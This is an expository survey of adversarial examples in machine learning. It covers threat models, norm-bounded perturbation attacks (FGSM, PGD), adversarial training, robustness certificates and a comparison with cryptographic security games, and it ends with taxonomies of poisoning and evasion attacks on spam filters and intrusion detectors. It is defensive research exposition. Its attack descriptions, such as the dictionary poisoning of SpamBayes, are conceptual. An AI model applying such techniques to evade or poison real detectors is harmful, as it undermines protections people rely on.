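# Security definitions and threat models for adversarial examples

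## Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. A spammer who misspells a word to get an advertisement past a filter has made one. So has a researcher who changes the label a program gives a photograph by altering the image too slightly for people to see. Since 2013, most work on defences has concerned altered images like this one, and most of that work assumes the same attacker, who receives an image and may change each pixel by a small fixed amount.

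The target is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Engineers collect labelled examples, called training data, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that this process assumes all the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Attackers can violate the assumption of a single distribution by sending inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the assumption of independence by finding one input that causes an error and sending it repeatedly.

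In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern by itself "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not simply a faint image of a gibbon.

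Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes this small matter because there are so many of them. Take a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so steps of 0.007 shift the sum by about 1,054 times m. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this makes the networks linear enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

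### Two definitions

Many papers define adversarial examples narrowly, along the lines of the panda example. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) starts with an image x of class y and adds a carefully crafted perturbation δ, usually one whose size stays under a threshold ε. If the classifier then outputs a class other than y, x + δ is an adversarial example.

The broad definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Goodfellow, who helped write that post and says he coined the term "adversarial examples", prefers this definition, which requires neither a clean starting image nor a small change. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took to confuse a vision model. The model tagged it only as "material". He defines errors relative to correct behaviour and treats human perception as the best available approximation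 of it for images, though other definitions of error exist. He also counts failed attempts as adversarial examples, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and could not be used to compare defences.

Under the broad definition, whether an input is adversarial depends on where it came from. The definition doesn't limit what the attacker may do, so those limits must be specified separately.

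### What a threat model contains

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and evaluators judge a defence against it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to falsify, since somebody can always change a classifier's output by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon.

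An attack is untargeted if its goal is any error, and targeted if its goal is one particular error. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack is an intruder at a secure building with face recognition, who needs the system to mistake them for someone with access rather than for a random stranger. Similarly, a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.

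Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge usually range from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's internals completely, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Black-box definitions vary in whether they allow a few queries or unlimited ones, and in whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the winning class. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule for military ciphers, which says that security should rest only on a small secret the defender can easily replace, because the design will leak.

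Secrecy also protects a model less than one might hope, because adversarial examples transfer between models. Attackers can train their own model, find inputs that make it err, and send those inputs to the real target. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which Liu and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images using four networks and tested them on a fifth that they had not used to make them. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they held out.

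The attacker's permitted actions are the hard part of a threat model to define. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) represents them as a function that takes an image and returns the set of images the attacker may submit in its place. In principle, this set could be anything. For malware, it could sensibly contain every program that still does the original's damage. For images, researchers nearly always define the set by distance from the original.

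### Measuring the size of a change

A norm summarizes the changes to an image's pixels as a single number. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

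| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, 0, −0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0, +0.80, 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of the original. The choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. An L∞ budget of 0.04 allows the first two changes in the table but not the third, which turns a dark pixel white. An L0 budget of one pixel allows the third change but not the first two.

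None of these norms measures what a person would notice. Shifting the three-pixel image one place to the right drops the last pixel from 0.80 to 0.20, an L∞ change of 0.60. In a real photograph, a shift like that is nearly invisible, as Jordan and colleagues point out, but the shifted image can lie far outside the norm ball.

### The standard rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found one game in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which never stated it. They call it the standard rules. The attacker receives a random correctly labelled input and may move it anywhere within a norm ball. In symbols, the defender wants this quantity to be small:

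$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The classifier is f, the input is x, the attacker's change is δ, and the true label of x is y. The loss L increases as the output gets worse. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the original panda, at 57.7%, has a loss of 0.55. After the attack, the model gives "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss is at least 4.96. The max selects the most damaging δ with an Lp norm of at most ε. The expectation 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over pairs (x, y) drawn at random from the data distribution 𝒟.

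If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the adversarial risk, which is the probability that a random input has an error somewhere in its norm ball. The true robust accuracy is one minus this risk.

Two features are easy to miss. The max sits inside the average, so the attacker sees each image before choosing the change but has no say in which image arrives. And the label y belongs to x, although the classifier receives x + δ. The rules take for granted that nothing in the ball has a different true class. For Goodfellow this is what makes the game convenient for research. Asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive, whereas a norm ball lets researchers copy the label from the nearest clean image and run the whole evaluation automatically. On his account ε should be as large as it can be without changing the class, and invisibility has nothing to do with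 it. (The values that people actually use, such as 8/255, have a history of their own.)

### Attacking and training

To attack, one has to find a good δ. With white-box access the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells, for each pixel, whether raising it would push the loss up or down. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, moves each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

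$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

If the gradient for the image were (2.1, −0.3, 0.7), the attacker would add ε, −ε and ε to its three pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back to the edge of the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

Adversarial training defends a model by replacing clean training images with attacked ones, keeping the correct labels, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a single expression in which the attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss and the defender chooses the parameters to minimise the average of that maximised loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with one-step attacks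 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the changes to raise the loss.

The 17.9%, though, is the error rate under one cheap attack, and a better attack might do more damage.

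### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after the attack used in the evaluation. If a classifier gets one of ten test images wrong before any attack, and five of the other nine have an error somewhere in their norm balls, its true robust accuracy on these images is 40%. An attack that finds only three of those five errors gives a measured figure of 60%. Because missed errors can only raise the measured figure, it is an upper bound on the true one, which for a defender is a bound "in the wrong direction", as Gilmer and colleagues put it. Evaluators cannot check every point in the ball, and Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

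The bound can be loose in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and re-measured the robust accuracy of 49 published models. It was lower than reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Another, by Pang and colleagues, fell from 31.4% to zero. One gradient attack in the package left that network at 89.48% accuracy, while a second gradient attack that maximised a different loss left it at 0.00%. Researchers call this pattern gradient masking, where the model has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow but still misclassifies many points in the ball.

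Some reported robust accuracies fall only slightly under stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein's package later reduced the accuracy under attack of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, a modest drop for a model that had been a public challenge for over two years.

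A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's prediction does not change anywhere in a given norm ball. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks. For one MNIST model, Croce and Hein quote a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under their own attack, so the true robust accuracy on that test set lies between the two.

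Without a certificate, an evaluator can do little better than run several different attacks, and even strong attacks miss some adversarial examples. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks, GRS and sAA, under L0 budgets. Pooled over the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 cases that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed. An evaluator who ran only one of them would have overestimated robustness.

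*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their robust accuracy against AutoAttack averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

Even if 75.28% is exactly right and no better attack ever lowers it, the figure covers only adversaries who stay inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues wrote that their formulation specifies "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", but that guarantee has the same limit. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Mądry, called the Lp threat model "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defended it as a useful exercise, because a model that fails even here will almost certainly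 fail against realistic attackers. That argument covers only defences that fail, so it leaves open what a defence that succeeds under this threat model has been shown to be secure against.

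## How cryptography defines security, and how the perturbation game compares

Cryptographers define what a scheme is secure against by writing a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger runs the scheme honestly, the adversary tries to do something the scheme should prevent, and the last line of the game states exactly when the adversary has won. Keeler and Smyth (2026) explain in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting, that the game is a probability experiment. The scheme counts as secure if no efficient adversary wins much more often than it would by guessing.

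### Telling two encrypted messages apart

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The indistinguishability game tests whether a ciphertext (an encrypted message) gives away which of two messages it contains:

1. The adversary names two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. The challenger generates a public key and a private key.
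3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get β, which is 0 or 1, and encrypts the message m_β.
4. The adversary receives the public key and the ciphertext.
5. The adversary outputs a guess β′, and wins if β′ = β.

The adversary can pick the pair of messages that is easiest to tell apart, so a scheme that is secure in this game protects every pair. They also know the encryption method and can encrypt as many messages of their own as they like. They lack only the private key and the result of the coin toss.

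These powers rule out any scheme in which the same message always produces the same ciphertext, because the adversary could encrypt m₀ and m₁, see which result matched the ciphertext it was given, and win every time. Encryption therefore has to be random. Keeler and Smyth show how this works with a small version of the ElGamal scheme, in which every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The private key is 6, and the public key is 8, the remainder of 5⁶. To vote for candidate m, a voter picks a random number r and sends the pair (5^r, 5^m × 8^r). A vote for candidate 2 becomes (10, 12) if r is 3, and (20, 9) if r is 5. With numbers this small, an adversary can try all 22 values of r, so real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long.

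### Advantage, negligible probability and reductions

An adversary who ignores the ciphertext and guesses still wins half the time. Cryptographers therefore look at the adversary's advantage, which is how far the chance of winning exceeds a stated baseline. An encryption scheme passes the test if every efficient adversary satisfies

$$\Pr[\beta'=\beta]\;\le\;\tfrac12+\mathrm{negl}(\kappa)$$

The security parameter κ sets the strength of the scheme, usually through the length of the key. A negligible function, written negl(κ), eventually falls below 1/κ^c for every constant c. One example is 2^−κ, which halves each time κ increases by 1 and is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at κ = 128. The function 1/κ¹⁰ is not negligible, even though it is only 2⁻⁷⁰ at κ = 128. An efficient adversary's running time grows no faster than some power of κ. This limit is needed because an adversary with unlimited time could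 try every private key.

To establish a claim about every efficient adversary, cryptographers use a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem experts believe is hard. No list of failed attacks could establish such a claim. Keeler and Smyth sketch a reduction for a voting scheme. Suppose adversary A can tell which of two votes an encrypted ballot contains. A second adversary, B, is playing against the underlying encryption. B passes A's two votes to the challenger as the two messages, gives the resulting ciphertext to A as a ballot, and repeats A's guess. B is right whenever A is, so a successful attack on the ballots is also a successful attack on the encryption.

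The chain of reasoning ends in a mathematical assumption, which for ElGamal is that someone who sees g^a and g^b, but not the secret exponents a and b, cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random value. The guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. A large quantum computer could recover the exponents with Shor's algorithm, which would make ElGamal insecure even though the reduction would still be correct.

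### The standard rules as a game

The standard rules fit the same format:

1. The challenger draws training data from the distribution 𝒟 and trains a classifier f.
2. The challenger draws a new labelled input (x, y) from 𝒟.
3. The adversary receives f, x and y, and submits an input x′.
4. The adversary wins if ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The adversarial risk is the best possible adversary's chance of winning. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a closely related game in which the adversary can query f but cannot inspect it. This version also has a natural baseline, the ordinary error rate, because an adversary who submits x unchanged wins whenever f misclassifies x.

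The perturbation game has much of what cryptographers ask for in a security definition. It states the adversary's powers explicitly and is generous in granting full knowledge of f. The winning condition is precise and can be checked with one subtraction and one run of the classifier. A claim of low adversarial risk covers every attacker who stays inside the ball, including those who use methods not yet invented. Garg and colleagues also point out that when the challenger's part takes little computation, anyone who claims to have broken a defence can prove it by winning the game. This property is why Croce and Hein could overturn so many published robustness figures.

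### A 20-point advantage

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier still ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026. Another model reached 75.28% against AutoAttack but ranks second because a further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

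Rounded, clean accuracy is 94% and robust accuracy is 74%. An adversary who changes nothing wins 6% of the time and a skilled one wins 26%, for an advantage of 20 percentage points. Because the 74% was measured by running attacks, the true advantage is at least that large. The advantage against a well-chosen encryption scheme might be 2⁻¹²⁸, smaller by a factor of nearly 10³⁸.

The difference grows with repeated attempts. An adversary who is given ten random images and needs only one success wins with probability 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. Someone who guessed 128-bit keys a billion times a second for a billion years would have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of finding the right one.

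The 26% is a share of images, because a trained classifier is usually a fixed program and each image either has an error in its norm ball or doesn't. The images with an error have no protection against an adversary who can find it. In the encryption game, the probability comes from random keys and coin tosses, so the bound holds for whichever messages the adversary picks.

The adversary's advantage can also be low because the classifier is bad. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right 10% of the time, and no attack makes it any worse, so the adversary's advantage is zero. RobustBench lists a less extreme case, a model with 44.73% clean accuracy and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The adversary's advantage is at most 12.5 points, which is lower than the 20 points above, but the model gets more than half of all clean images wrong. Encryption has the same problem, since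 a scheme that discarded the message and sent random digits would be perfectly indistinguishable. Cryptographers rule out such schemes by separately requiring that decryption recover the message. Image classifiers never reach perfect accuracy on clean images, so a robustness claim needs both the clean accuracy and the adversary's advantage.

A weak encryption scheme can often be rescued by raising κ. The perturbation game has no such setting. Shrinking ε does reduce the adversary's success, but only by taking away some of the adversary's permitted moves. The more promising candidate is scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas for the resulting loss. With perfect synthetic data, one of these formulas becomes

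$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{T^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss never falls below E, however large N and T become, and the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. (Part of this ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer show their original class.) Even without E, the other two terms shrink only as fixed powers of N and T, which is exactly the rate of decline that the definition of "negligible" excludes.

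Getting close to the ceiling would also take a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Progress has been slow by cryptographic standards. Between Mądry's 2017 network and the 2024 record, the adversary's success rate fell by about half, from 56% to 26%, which is roughly the effect of adding one bit to a cryptographic key.

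### No hard problem underneath

A classifier could be secure even if errors exist in most norm balls, as long as nobody could find them. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn data of any length into an output of fixed length, are a precedent. Two inputs with the same output must exist, but for a good hash function no efficient search will find such a pair. If adversarial examples were equally hard to find, a reduction could prove it.

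Garg and colleagues built a task where this works. They start with any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes and alter the data so that each input includes a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The key for checking is also attached to the input, in an error-correcting code that makes it hard to replace. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if it is invalid.

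An adversary must now either forge a valid signature for the changed input or replace the checking key with their own. Forging a signature is infeasible for an efficient adversary, and replacing the key means altering more of the encoded key than the budget allows. So an efficient adversary's success rate exceeds the classifier's ordinary error rate by at most a negligible amount. An adversary with unlimited computing power could forge the signature by exhaustive search and would succeed about as often as against the original classifier.

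This is a real reduction, but the robustness comes entirely from the signature. The underlying classifier is as fragile as before, and ordinary photographs aren't signed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for practical problems such as image classification. They argue that the result shows computational hardness can help a defender, which nobody had proved before. They also prove a partial converse. For data that a computer can generate efficiently, any such gap between efficient and unlimited adversaries implies that some problems in NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) are hard on average. Nobody has proved that such hard problems exist.

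Computational hardness can also work against the defender. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task for which a highly robust classifier exists, but which no efficient algorithm can learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

### From winning the game to causing harm

People who encrypt their messages worry that an eavesdropper will learn something about what they wrote. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) proved, under a hardness assumption, that their scheme makes it hard on average to extract any information about a message from its ciphertext, whatever the set of possible messages and their probabilities. Cryptographers call this kind of protection semantic security, meaning that a ciphertext gives an efficient adversary no useful help in working out any fact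 about the message.

Semantic security sounds much stronger than winning or losing a guessing game about two messages, but the two are equivalent. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, gave a short proof for facts that an adversary can check after guessing them. Suppose that a vote is equally likely to be for any of four parties, so that a blind guess at the party is right 25% of the time, and that some eavesdropper gets it right 45% of the time from the ciphertext. To play the indistinguishability game, draw two votes at random, let the challenger encrypt one of them, and run the eavesdropper on the result. If the eavesdropper's answer fits only one of the two votes, name that vote. Otherwise toss a coin. The answer fits the encrypted vote 45% of the time and the unrelated vote 25% of the time, so the chance of winning is

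$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.45-0.25)=0.60$$

A 20-point leak therefore gives the adversary a 10-point advantage in the game. So if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage, no efficient eavesdropper learns more than a negligible amount about the message. This theorem justifies testing security with an artificial coin-toss game.

The perturbation game has no such theorem, and cannot have one without a further premise about attackers. A classifier's score in the game does not depend on its answers outside the norm balls around the inputs that 𝒟 produces. If 𝒟 produces only upright photographs, for example, a classifier could have perfect robust accuracy and still mislabel every upside-down photograph. The theorem would need the premise that attackers stay inside the balls, which is a claim about how people behave and cannot be proved mathematically.

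Cryptographic games also leave out some attackers. The indistinguishability game covers an eavesdropper who reads ciphertexts but does not tamper with them. In the miniature ElGamal example, an attacker who sees the ballot (10, 12) can multiply its second number by 5 to get (10, 14), which is a valid encryption of a vote for candidate 3 instead of candidate 2. The attacker has shifted the vote by one candidate without learning what it was. Cryptographers responded with stronger games, in which the adversary may also request decryptions of other ciphertexts, and proved which kinds of security imply which. Being narrow therefore does not disqualify a game, but the perturbation game lacks proved links of this kind to attacks outside the ball.

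### When nobody can compute the winning condition

One way to close the gap between the game and the harm is to write the harm directly into the winning condition. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) do this in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, with a game meant to cover classifiers, chatbots and agents. Its central element is a predicate φ, a yes-or-no test of whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context. "Acceptable" here means correct, useful and harmless. (If a user asks an assistant for their next meeting and it answers "the one which follows your current meeting", the answer is correct but fails φ because it is useless.)

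The challenger trains the model, and the adversary then chooses a prompt and, if the rules allow, the context. A list of flags sets the adversary's other powers, such as seeing the model, querying it or tampering with its training data. The adversary wins if the result fails φ, unless a second predicate, ψ, marks the win as trivial. For example, an adversary who trained a model to output the claim that elephants can fly would not win by getting it to output that claim.

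To set the baseline, Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody interferes with it. The adversary's advantage is then

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\Pr[\text{adversary wins}]-(1-p)$$

With p = 0.94 and a 26% chance of winning, the adversary's advantage is again 20 percentage points. The system is secure if no efficient adversary's advantage exceeds a stated bound. The attacker in this game is unrestricted because there is no starting image or norm ball.

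To get a sensible baseline, one would have to restrict the prompts to those that ordinary users send. The definition of completeness lets any efficient algorithm choose the prompt, as long as it does not see the model. For an image classifier, that algorithm could submit adversarial images made with a different model, since these often transfer. Then p would be close to zero, and even a very effective attack by someone who could see the model would have almost no advantage.

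The larger difficulty is φ, which Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement. Without it, the last line of the game cannot run. Nobody can compute p or the advantage exactly, and an attacker who claims a win cannot prove it automatically. Human judges can estimate both numbers on a sample, but they may disagree, and they cannot establish the claim about all efficient adversaries.

Some benefits of a formal definition survive. Villa and colleagues prove, for instance, that a designer can split φ into two conditions and combine a system that proposes results meeting the first with one that rejects results failing the second. If each part is complete and secure for its own condition, the combination is complete and secure for both. The proof works whether or not anyone can compute φ. As with the reduction for ballots, though, the proof only shows that the combination is secure if its parts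 are, and somebody still has to establish that they are.

An uncomputable φ is also hard to avoid. In discussing filters for harmful output, Villa and colleagues observe that a program that could recognize harm would itself be the filter. Similarly, a program that could compute the true label of every image would be the perfect classifier, and no defense would be needed. A challenger can judge a problem it cannot solve only if it knows the answer beforehand. In the encryption game, it knows the answer because it tossed the coin. In the perturbation game, it knows y from the test set, and the norm ball is meant to keep y correct after the adversary changes the image. Both games replace a condition that is hard to check with one that is easy to check. A theorem justifies this replacement for encryption, while for image classification it rests only on the hope that small changes don't alter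 the label.

### What a certificate proves

Certificates are the perturbation game's closest equivalent to a security proof, because they also cover attacks that nobody has tried. They differ from reduction proofs in almost every other way.

| | Certificate | Reduction proof for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One input to one trained model | All messages, with randomly chosen keys |
| Adversaries covered | All those inside the ball, with unlimited computing power | Efficient ones |
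| Unproved assumption | None | A particular problem is hard |
| Conclusion | The prediction is the same everywhere in the ball | The adversary's advantage is negligible |

A robustness certificate covers stronger adversaries and needs weaker assumptions than a cryptographic security proof, but its conclusion is weaker. It guarantees only that the model's prediction stays the same under the allowed perturbations. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that this prediction may be consistently wrong.

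Their example uses randomized smoothing, a common method that adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts how often the classifier picks each class. If the leading class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, the prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. (In practice p₁ and p₂ are estimates, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.) Now take a classifier that ignores its input and answers "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives every image in the world a certified radius of 0.34. The certificates are valid and the classifier is useless.

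An adversarial example can have a certificate for the same reason. A deployed system receives x′ without seeing x, so it computes a certificate for a ball around x′. If the attack worked, the certificate guarantees that small further changes won't change the wrong answer. The certificate doesn't distinguish this case from a clean image with the right answer. Cullen and colleagues add that a published radius helps attackers by showing them the minimum distance at which a search is worthwhile.

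A certificate is also limited by its choice of norm. Cullen and colleagues give a general conversion between norms. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 certificate of radius r covers every L∞ change only up to r/√3072. A radius of 0.34 protects against L∞ changes of about 0.006, or 1.6/255, and covering the usual budget of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74. The conversion is a proved link between two games, like the links cryptographers prove between theirs, but it weakens quickly as images get larger.

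Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They accept that partial protection is still protection, but fear that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent. Their argument is strongest for a user who looks at the certificate of a single incoming image. It is much weaker against certified accuracy measured on labelled test data, which counts an image only if the prediction is correct and stays constant within the perturbation budget. If certified accuracy is 60% at budget ε, then for about 60% of inputs from the same distribution, no attacker who stays within ε can cause an error.

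## Threat taxonomies from spam filtering to deep learning

Robust accuracy is relevant to security only if real attackers stay inside the norm ball. In the 2000s, researchers working on spam filters and intrusion detectors could observe real attackers, and they described what those attackers wanted, knew and could change. They published much of this work before the demonstration that a perturbed image of a panda could be classified as a gibbon, but neural network researchers adopted little of it.

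### Three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its running example. The detector labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion, and it may keep retraining as traffic changes.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes the trained model already makes. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful past the classifier (a false negative), from availability attacks, which make the system useless to legitimate users, usually by getting it to block harmless inputs (false positives). Specificity runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one particular email or intrusion, to indiscriminate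 ones, where any of a large class will do.

The axes are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack. The table leaves out specificity, since an attacker can aim most of these attacks at one victim or at many. Its examples come from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which gives the longer version of the taxonomy.

| | Against a spam filter | Against an intrusion detector |
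|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Send harmless emails built from the words of a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to pass them | Put an irrelevant feature in every early attack, so that the detector learns to look for it, then leave it out |
| Causative, availability | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary email | Pose as an infected machine and imitate requests to some service, so that the detector learns to block that service |
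| Exploratory, integrity | Misspell suspicious words or add innocent ones | Rewrite an exploit so that every short sequence of system calls in it also occurs in normal use |
| Exploratory, availability | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox | Send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, so that the detector blocks it |

The forged intrusions in the bottom row are hypothetical, but researchers had already built the other attacks on intrusion detectors. To illustrate mis-training a spam filter, Barreno and colleagues rearrange the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second message is harmless, but a filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish it from the first.

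Barreno and colleagues tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. The user marks them as spam, the filter retrains, and it starts treating ordinary words as signs of spam. With an English dictionary, a small number of these emails made the filter misclassify about 10% of legitimate mail, which they consider enough to make it unusable. A list of 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups did more damage because it included slang and misspellings. The attacker hopes the user will switch the filter off and see the advertisements.

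The standard rules do not cover this attack. The filter may correctly label every dictionary email as spam. The attack causes errors later, on messages the attacker did not tamper with.

### Costs instead of errors

Barreno and colleagues (2010) also describe attacks as games, but they score them differently from the perturbation game. The defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker picks a procedure for producing inputs. The two then settle up according to the total

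$$\sum_{(x,y)} C\big(x,\,f(x),\,y\big)$$

where C is the cost of giving input x the label f(x) when its true label is y. Adversarial risk is the special case in which C is 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, averaged over the inputs. In general C depends on x too, so two errors of the same type can have very different costs. The taxonomy gives C its rough shape. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives, and a targeted attack puts them on a handful of inputs.

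Suppose a merchant gets a rival's spam filter to block one email out of 10,000, and that email is a $50,000 order. The attack has succeeded completely, even though it raised the filter's error rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

A successful evasion can also be worthless to the attacker if disguising the message ruins its value. Suppose a spammer earns $100 from a batch of plainly worded advertisements, $60 if the key words are misspelled, and $2 if the text is so garbled that hardly anyone can read it. If a filter stops the first two versions but lets the garbled one through, it fails on a yes-or-no score, yet the spammer has lost 98% of the income and may well give up. Barreno and colleagues make the same point, noting that obfuscation may make a message worse at selling, which limits how much obfuscation is practical.

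The attacker and the defender each have a cost function. Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that one side's loss is the other's gain, but only to simplify the exposition. In practice, someone who loses a $50,000 order because of a spammer may lose far more than the spammer ever earns.

Several early papers modeled attacks using penalties for the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) assigned a known penalty to each change the attacker made, and Lowd and Meek (2005) looked for the message with the lowest penalty that a filter would let through. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe an extension of Lowd and Meek's problem, which they call near-optimal evasion. In this version, a spammer whose preferred message is blocked probes the filter with a limited number of queries, then sends the acceptable message closest to the original.

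Huang and colleagues measure closeness with Lp distances, among other measures, so the norms of the perturbation game were already in use. In their work, distance measured how much the attacker had given up by changing the message they wanted to send. A perturbation budget replaces this gradual penalty with a hard limit, allowing any change up to ε without penalty and forbidding larger ones. The standard rules also measure distance from an image that the attacker received at random and has no reason to care about.

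Huang and colleagues point out that near-optimal evasion is itself an idealization. A real spammer doesn't need the best message that gets past the filter, only one that is good enough. Spammers also have to send actual emails, while in the theory they can query any combination of feature values, including ones that no email could produce.

### What attackers know and can change

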